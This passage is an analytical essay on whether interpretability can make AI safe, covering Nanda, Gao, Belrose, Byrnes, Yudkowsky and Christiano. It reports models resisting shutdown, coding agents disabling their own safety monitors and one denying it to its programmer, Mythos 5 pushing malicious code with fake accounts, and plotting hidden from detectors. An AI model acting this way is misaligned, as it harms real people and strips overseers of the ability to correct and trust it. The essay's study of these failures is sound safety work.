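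The unexplained part is probably not just noise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that larger sparse autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, and that the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing.

The comparison with probes was not entirely fair to sparse autoencoders as a safety tool, because a probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and developers have no examples of a motive they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, but made further research on them a lower priority and thought the field had probably put too much effort into them.

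### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of his field was probably dead. He saw no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition led companies to deploy systems at or above human level. This is very close to the claim that researchers won't be able to read networks completely in time, and Nanda has spent years trying to read them. But he also thinks that partial understanding is valuable. In Wiblin's summary of his view, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a great help if developers combined it with other safeguards.

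*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this the policy of his team. The team gave up on complete reverse engineering and now chooses tasks with measurable results, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested. It tries the simplest method first, which may be reading the chain of thought, and develops something more complicated only if that fails. The team changed course partly because it was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own, and partly because most interpretability methods struggle with the models that now matter most, which are large, reason at length and act over many steps.

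In the team's study of shutdown resistance, models were solving maths problems when they learned that a shutdown was coming, and some of them interfered with it. A researcher read their chains of thought and found, without needing to look at any activations, that these models treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. When the team added an instruction that allowing the shutdown was more important than the maths, the resistance disappeared.

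Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to the post that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another critic feared that researchers would take on the extra work of studying a model's internals but still have to beat less demanding methods on the same measure, so projects that taught people something about the model without winning would not survive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the opposite objection. He had been sceptical of reverse engineering for years, and called its disappointing results "entirely foreseeable".

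Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas someone who can inspect the whole program may discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also expects deep understanding to remain useful when future systems no longer resemble today's. He cites weight-sparse networks as progress, since a circuit that once needed more than two dozen attention heads now has a counterpart of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and channels. But he concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

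A commenter doubted that people could meet Gao's standard, because no one can hold all the detail of a model in mind. To answer even one question about the model completely, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. This is a strong objection to demanding complete understanding, but Gao's work could still be useful if it fell well short of that. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and thought the field would make better progress if both kept publishing.

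### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would work something like an MRI scan for AI, able to find lying, a desire for power and many other problems even in very advanced models. But he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan might come several years after the systems for which it mattered most.

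Researchers have made real progress since he wrote. In early 2025 a researcher needed hours to explain how a model completed one short sentence. A year later, Anthropic was using English descriptions of activations to investigate its newest models before release, and had found faulty training data that way. But the target is high because it includes the words "reliably" and "most". An agent that finds a planted motive at most 15% of the time isn't reliable, and the best-documented successes concern a handful of problems that researchers already had some reason to investigate. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has about 13 months left as of December 2026. Judging by the published results, it will probably miss the target unless its methods improve much faster than they have so far or AI takes over much of the research.

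### What researchers can say about a model's aims

Large models are no longer completely inscrutable. Researchers can sometimes detect that a model has internally flagged a possible test or a wrong answer, or is taking a grader into account, even when its output mentions none of this. In favourable cases, they can change the relevant activation and see whether the behaviour changes too. With the rigged calculator, they could tentatively answer whether a model had planned to deceive someone.

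Researchers cannot show that a model has no dangerous aim. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden motive, and that an audit catches 15% of these and never raises a false alarm. It finds 15 and passes the other 985, of which 85 still have the motive. A model that passes therefore has an 8.6% chance of having a hidden motive, down from 10% before the audit. Repeating the audit would help only if the repeats caught some of the models that the first one missed.

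No one can list a large model's aims from its weights. Researchers have learned the most about models' motives from methods, including NLAs and probes, that read activations, which exist only while a model is processing something. If an aim affects a model only once the model has a real chance to seize power, its activations may show no sign of that aim before then.

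## Whether understanding a network is necessary or sufficient for making it safe

People need to read a network's aims only if they have no other way to make it safe. Some optimists think gradients offer another way, because developers can use them to shape a network whether or not anyone understands the result. Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that understanding is not sufficient, because developers could read a network's plans and still not know how to build a network with better ones.

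### Shaping a network without explaining it

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, introduced what she called the white box argument in her essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. Later that year she and the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued at greater length that AI is easy to control, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Keeping any complicated system in order means repeatedly noticing problems, choosing remedies and applying them. Belrose compares how well people can do this with children and with neural networks. Parents see a child's behaviour but almost nothing of the 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections that produce it. Brain scans show only coarse traces of activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons. Parents therefore rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and sometimes a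 child does the opposite of what they want to rebel. Belrose finds it striking that most people still turn out reasonably kind.

Developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, computes how to adjust all the weights at once to improve any score developers choose, even if they don't know what any of the weights mean. Belrose thinks evolution already uses a crude version of this method. The brain's reward system directly adjusts connections between neurons, using rules simple enough to fit in the genome, and it reliably produces empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Developers fill the same role for an AI and can use much more sophisticated rewards.

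Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, doubts that children are evidence of how well crude methods work. He thinks children become kind mostly because of innate drives. Crediting parents for that kindness sounds to him almost as absurd as crediting them for the child's four-chambered heart. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write, but nobody knows what those lines are. Developers who train a model on human ratings approximate the preferences of adults, which he thinks are quite different from the innate drives that helped produce them.

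### Access and explanation

Byrnes, tired of arguing over the terms "white box" and "black box", proposed two facts that both sides should accept. First, developers can see every weight and activation in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which nobody could do even to a mouse brain. Second, a satisfying explanation of why the model output "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work. An aeroplane's designers could probably explain much sooner why it tended to pitch left in low air pressure.

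A commenter on Byrnes's post expected that a rigorous way to answer such questions would exist in less than a decade. That prediction now looks closer to correct, at least for the short prompts on which circuit tracing works.

Critics of Belrose also complained that access is of little use without knowledge. Someone walking past a dumpster could easily take a suitcase full of money from it, but won't if they don't know it is there. In a similar reply, Soares agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability undermined that hope. Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the argument. It was about how much control gradients give a developer, even one who has no idea how the network works, and had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

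Explaining a system and controlling it are different abilities, and either can exist without the other. A simple thermostat with a broken dial, for example, is easy to explain but impossible to adjust. Belrose accepts that a complete description of a language model would be too complex for anyone to hold in mind. She also thinks interpretability has a poor record in alignment compared with training on human feedback. The reply that access isn't understanding is therefore true, but it doesn't refute her argument, which depends on whether gradients give enough control.

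### What a gradient can correct

Belrose argues that if an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, further training will almost surely make it less likely to do so. She writes that gradient descent takes all of a network's thoughts into account and favours the simplest network that scores well, and that such a plan doesn't help a model earn better ratings.

But gradient descent responds to a weight only if changing it would change the score on the training examples. Add a third unit, C = ReLU(x + y − 2), with an outgoing weight of 5, to the nine-parameter network from the first section. On the four training inputs, x + y is never more than 2, so C is zero and the answers are still right. The slope of the squared error with respect to C's outgoing weight is

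2 × (error) × C = 0

so gradient descent leaves the 5 alone. On the input (2, 2), which did not occur in training, C is 2 and adds 10 to the output.

Belrose's point about simplicity answers this example well. Nothing in training would have pushed C's weight up to 5, because C never improved the score. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight that does nothing useful, 100,000 steps reduce a 5 to about 0.0002. A plot that stayed inactive throughout training would therefore be unlikely to form, or to last if it did.

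Her answer is weaker when a bad aim earns good scores. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in a comment on Byrnes's post. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever a model makes them happy, and the model knows about the button. In training, aiming to make people happy and aiming to get the button pressed lead to the same outputs, so they earn the same scores. It was not obvious to Marks which aim the model would learn, since both seem about equally simple for a system that knows a lot about the world. He agreed with Belrose and Pope that developers have real advantages over parents, but he still worried that a model might behave well while it knew it was in training and pursue other goals afterwards. If a model behaves well because it is planning to deceive its trainers, gradient descent would tend to strengthen that planning.

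Byrnes mainly worried that the case for easy control assumed future AI would resemble today's language models. If an AI keeps changing its own weights as it works, even its reading the news gives developers reason to doubt their earlier tests. Belrose replied that her argument covers any AI that developers align with gradients, and that they could let the AI keep learning during the tests and see what happened.

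### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases from its internal coding work that bear on this argument. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off security alerts on October 3 while fixing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not count these incidents among its most severe.

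OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. It had not determined whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

The company had all the access that Belrose describes. It could read every weight in both models and retrain them, but it still did not know whether the agent took an instruction about chat messages too literally or tended to evade monitoring. The two problems need different remedies. Examples that clarify such instructions should help with the first, but punishing the cases of evasion that developers catch might teach the agent to evade more carefully. Developers have to decide what to score highly before gradients can move a model towards it.

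OpenAI could contain such agents without knowing why they did it, by putting the monitor on a separate computer that they can't reach. This would work whatever the agents' aims were, like the cut-off switch on Omohundro's robot butler. But it wouldn't change those aims, and a more capable agent might find a way to reach the other computer.

### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a more serious incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a standard kind of security exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people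 and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the attack by replaying it in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

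These results complicate any plan to make AI safe by reading what it believes. The model could correctly say who would be harmed and attack anyway, so finding that answer inside it would not have been enough to predict what it was about to do. An investigator would also have needed to know whether the belief affected the model's choices. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make monitoring harder, since a monitor might accept a model's statement that nobody in the scenario is real.

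Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Suppose the rate of attacks in tests falls from 20% to 5%. The rate in real use should also be about 5% if better training is the reason, but it may still be 20% if awareness is the whole reason. If a model recognises every test, test results alone cannot distinguish these cases, however many tests there are.

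Some understanding of the network's internals may be necessary here, but much less than a full explanation. Researchers could subtract the newer models' signal for being evaluated, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the attacks became more frequent.

AISI also took precautions that did not require understanding the network. It improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests, and stopped leaving internet access on by default. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated.

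Belrose is largely right that developers can proceed by correcting a system's failures if people can see and survive those failures. The argument is much weaker for a system that recognises tests and could do irreversible harm the first time it acts differently outside them. Its developers would need either some way to examine its aims or a theory of training good enough to predict them.

### From finding a plot to preventing one

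In item 26 of the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky supposes that people know what is going on inside the matrices while an AGI is still too weak to kill them. He thinks that if DeepMind then refused to run the system and another company's AI destroyed the world two years later, humanity would only have died "with more dignity". He argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not show anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't.

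The problem of the rival company is political, and a discovery that persuaded every developer to stop would solve it, at least for a while. The technical problem would remain, because developers can find a danger in a network without knowing how to remove it.

Sometimes, though, a diagnosis does lead to a fix, as when Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language to faulty training data. Developers who can read networks reliably can also compare training methods. If one method produces plotting in 30 models out of 100 and another in three, they learn something about how to build the next model. Yudkowsky is right in item 26 that detecting a problem doesn't tell developers how to build a safe model, but he understates how much detection could help them find out. That help will be limited if stronger models fail in ways that weaker ones never do, and elsewhere in the list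 Yudkowsky expects about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems to appear only after it can deceive its programmers.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, agreed in his June 2022 reply to the list that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that they could learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. In Christiano's view, researchers could learn a great deal that way, and the harder problem was that nothing would force companies to wait for the results.

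### Training against a detector

Yudkowsky warns in item 27 that if a developer trains a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the training also favours bad thoughts that the detector can't find.

Suppose that when a model has a chance to cheat, 90% of its thoughts about it are aligned, 8% are plots that the detector catches and 2% are plots that it misses. Each round of training halves the weight of whatever the detector flags and leaves the rest unchanged. After ten rounds, the caught plots have shrunk by a factor of 1,024. The shares, scaled to add up to 100%, are:

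| Type of thought | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 97.8% |
| Plots the detector catches | 8% | 0.01% |
| Plots the detector misses | 2% | 2.2% |

Training has improved the model by cutting plotting from 10% of its thoughts to 2.2%. But the alarms have fallen by a factor of more than 900, mostly because the detector used to catch four plots in five and now catches about one in 250. Developers who trusted the detector would conclude that they had almost eliminated plotting.

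The outcome is much worse if hidden plotting also slightly raises the model's scores. If each round multiplies the weight of hidden plotting by 1.1, it makes up 72% of the model's thoughts about cheating after 50 rounds, and the detector rarely fires.

Developers can keep the detector out of training and use it only on finished models. But if they discard every model that fails and train another until one passes, they are still selecting for plots the detector misses. If 80 of 1,000 finished models have a plot that the detector catches and 20 have one that it misses, 920 models pass, and 2.2% of those are plotting, the same share as in the table. Discarding models has one advantage over training against the detector, which is that it cannot turn a detectable plot into a hidden one, whereas gradient descent can adjust a flagged thought a little at a time until the detector no longer flags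 it.

In later experiments, training against a detector sometimes taught models to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Item 27 is therefore a good reason to keep some detectors out of training. It is a weaker reason to doubt detectors in general, because it concerns how developers use them.

### Plans that people cannot check

Items 28 to 30 would apply even if nobody had trained against the detector and every thought was readable. An AGI examines options that its overseers would never think of, so they can't anticipate everything it might do (item 28). Its actions also take effect through a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell from the actions alone whether the results will be good (item 29). In item 30 Yudkowsky adds that a plan strong enough to stop others from building dangerous AGI would have to depend on facts that only the AGI had worked out. He concludes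 that people couldn't check any such plan and then carry it out safely.

An honest system could explain its plan and point out the dangers, so these items matter most if the system is hiding something. According to item 31, a system that understands its situation can deceive people through what it chooses to show them, even about whether it has that understanding. This supports the view that understanding a network is necessary for making it safe, while items 26 to 30 are reasons to think it isn't sufficient.

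Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, about how hard checking is. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If AI produces alignment research, people may be able to judge it even though they could not have written it. Christiano also disliked the idea that everything depends on one drastic act. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, for example by improving alignment research or by demonstrating the risks convincingly.

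People can test the answer to a multiplication exactly, but they can't do the same for a plan to build a new kind of factory. They can confirm that the factory makes what it should without finding the one component that will later do something else. Checking that a plan achieves its purpose is often easy. Checking that it causes no harm is harder, because people have to examine everything it might affect, and the planner may know where they won't look. Christiano's reply is therefore most convincing for work that people can divide into small steps and test before anyone relies on it, while Yudkowsky's items are most convincing for a single large action that people have to approve or reject as a whole.

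### Segerie's case against the field

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, criticised nearly every reason given for working on interpretability. He thought that using it to catch deceptive models was out of reach, and that trying to list all of a model's features to find dangerous ones was bound to fail. He also feared that the field could do harm by making people feel more in control than they were, and that its discoveries could make AI more capable. His example of the second risk was the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional answer at each layer. Engineers had used something very similar to make models run faster.

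Soares has a similar fear. He expects people who understand networks to see how to make them much more capable before they see how to align them, so understanding helps only if capabilities work stops in the meantime.

Segerie's larger complaint was that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability when coordination between companies and governments could do more. He thought enough coordination would ensure humanity's survival, but he saw no level of interpretability that would. On the technical side, he preferred prevention, with developers building systems that have to reason in English so that overseers could read the reasoning instead of the activations. He put the chance that early human-level AI would work this way at about 60%.

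Segerie had quoted a researcher on how hard it is to find deception with interpretability. The researcher replied that he considered the other methods even harder. A model that reasons in writing need not write its deception down legibly. He also thought that safety tests might become the main tool of AI governance, and that good tests would probably need interpretability. A researcher at Google DeepMind described the team's work as a bet on new abilities that other alignment methods could use. Another critic of the field supported Segerie on the evidence. Although researchers had usually published their best cases, replacing part of a network with their explanation of it often made the network perform worse than a far smaller model.

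Segerie later said that some of his claims were no longer correct and that sparse autoencoders and related techniques had made him more hopeful about interpretability, but he stood by his view of what to prioritize. The alternative he recommended has since weakened too, because several leading models became harder to monitor through their written reasoning in 2026, while methods for reading activations were improving. The detector example, however, supports his warning about a false sense of control.

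### One layer among several

In May 2025 Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because its methods leave too much of a network unexplained. He thought methods that rely on behaviour also had serious weaknesses. He saw no approach that would be highly reliable for a superintelligence and recommended combining several imperfect ones.

Suppose behavioural tests miss 50% of deceptive models, and a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 40%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 20%. Adding a third independent method that reads activations and misses 85%, roughly how often Anthropic's AI investigators failed to find a planted motive, would lower that to 17%.

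However, the layers may not miss deceptive models independently. A model that recognises a test may also avoid writing anything incriminating. In the worst case, every model that gets past the monitor also passes the tests, and the first two layers together miss 40%. If the third layer catches 15% of those, the share missed falls to 34%. The third layer would catch many more if it were especially good at detecting models that are careful about what they write. Even a weak method of reading activations is worth having if it fails for different reasons than the other layers do, but these figures are nowhere near good enough for a system that could kill everyone.

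### A warning that could justify stopping

Interpretability could also help in a way that Item 26 does not rule out. If developers found clear evidence that a system was planning to kill people, they might persuade their rivals and governments to stop. They could do this without knowing how to build a safe system.

Such a warning would have to be convincing, which is difficult when the danger is rare. Suppose ten models in 1,000 are plotting, and a detector catches eight of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990. Only eight of its roughly 58 alarms would be real. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have a good argument for ignoring any one of them. Researchers could make an alarm more convincing by changing the suspicious activations and showing that the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, or by finding the same plan with an unrelated method.

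The warnings of 2026 came from behaviour. People knew about Mythos 5's attack because it happened, and they could study it because it did no harm. The Korea Times notes that OpenAI's disclosure added to calls for tighter oversight of AI. A warning from a network's internals could come before the system acts, which matters most when its first act could be the only one it needs.

Belrose opposes a pause, arguing that it would confine alignment researchers to existing models and move other research to countries with looser rules. A pause could also end abruptly. If the computing power available for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, developers would be able to buy 16 times as much after ten years, and could make a sudden jump when the pause ended. Yudkowsky agrees in item 4 that restraint by the leading companies only postpones the danger, unless progress in both hardware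 and software stops worldwide. But a delay would still be very valuable to someone who thinks researchers could learn to understand networks if they had more time.
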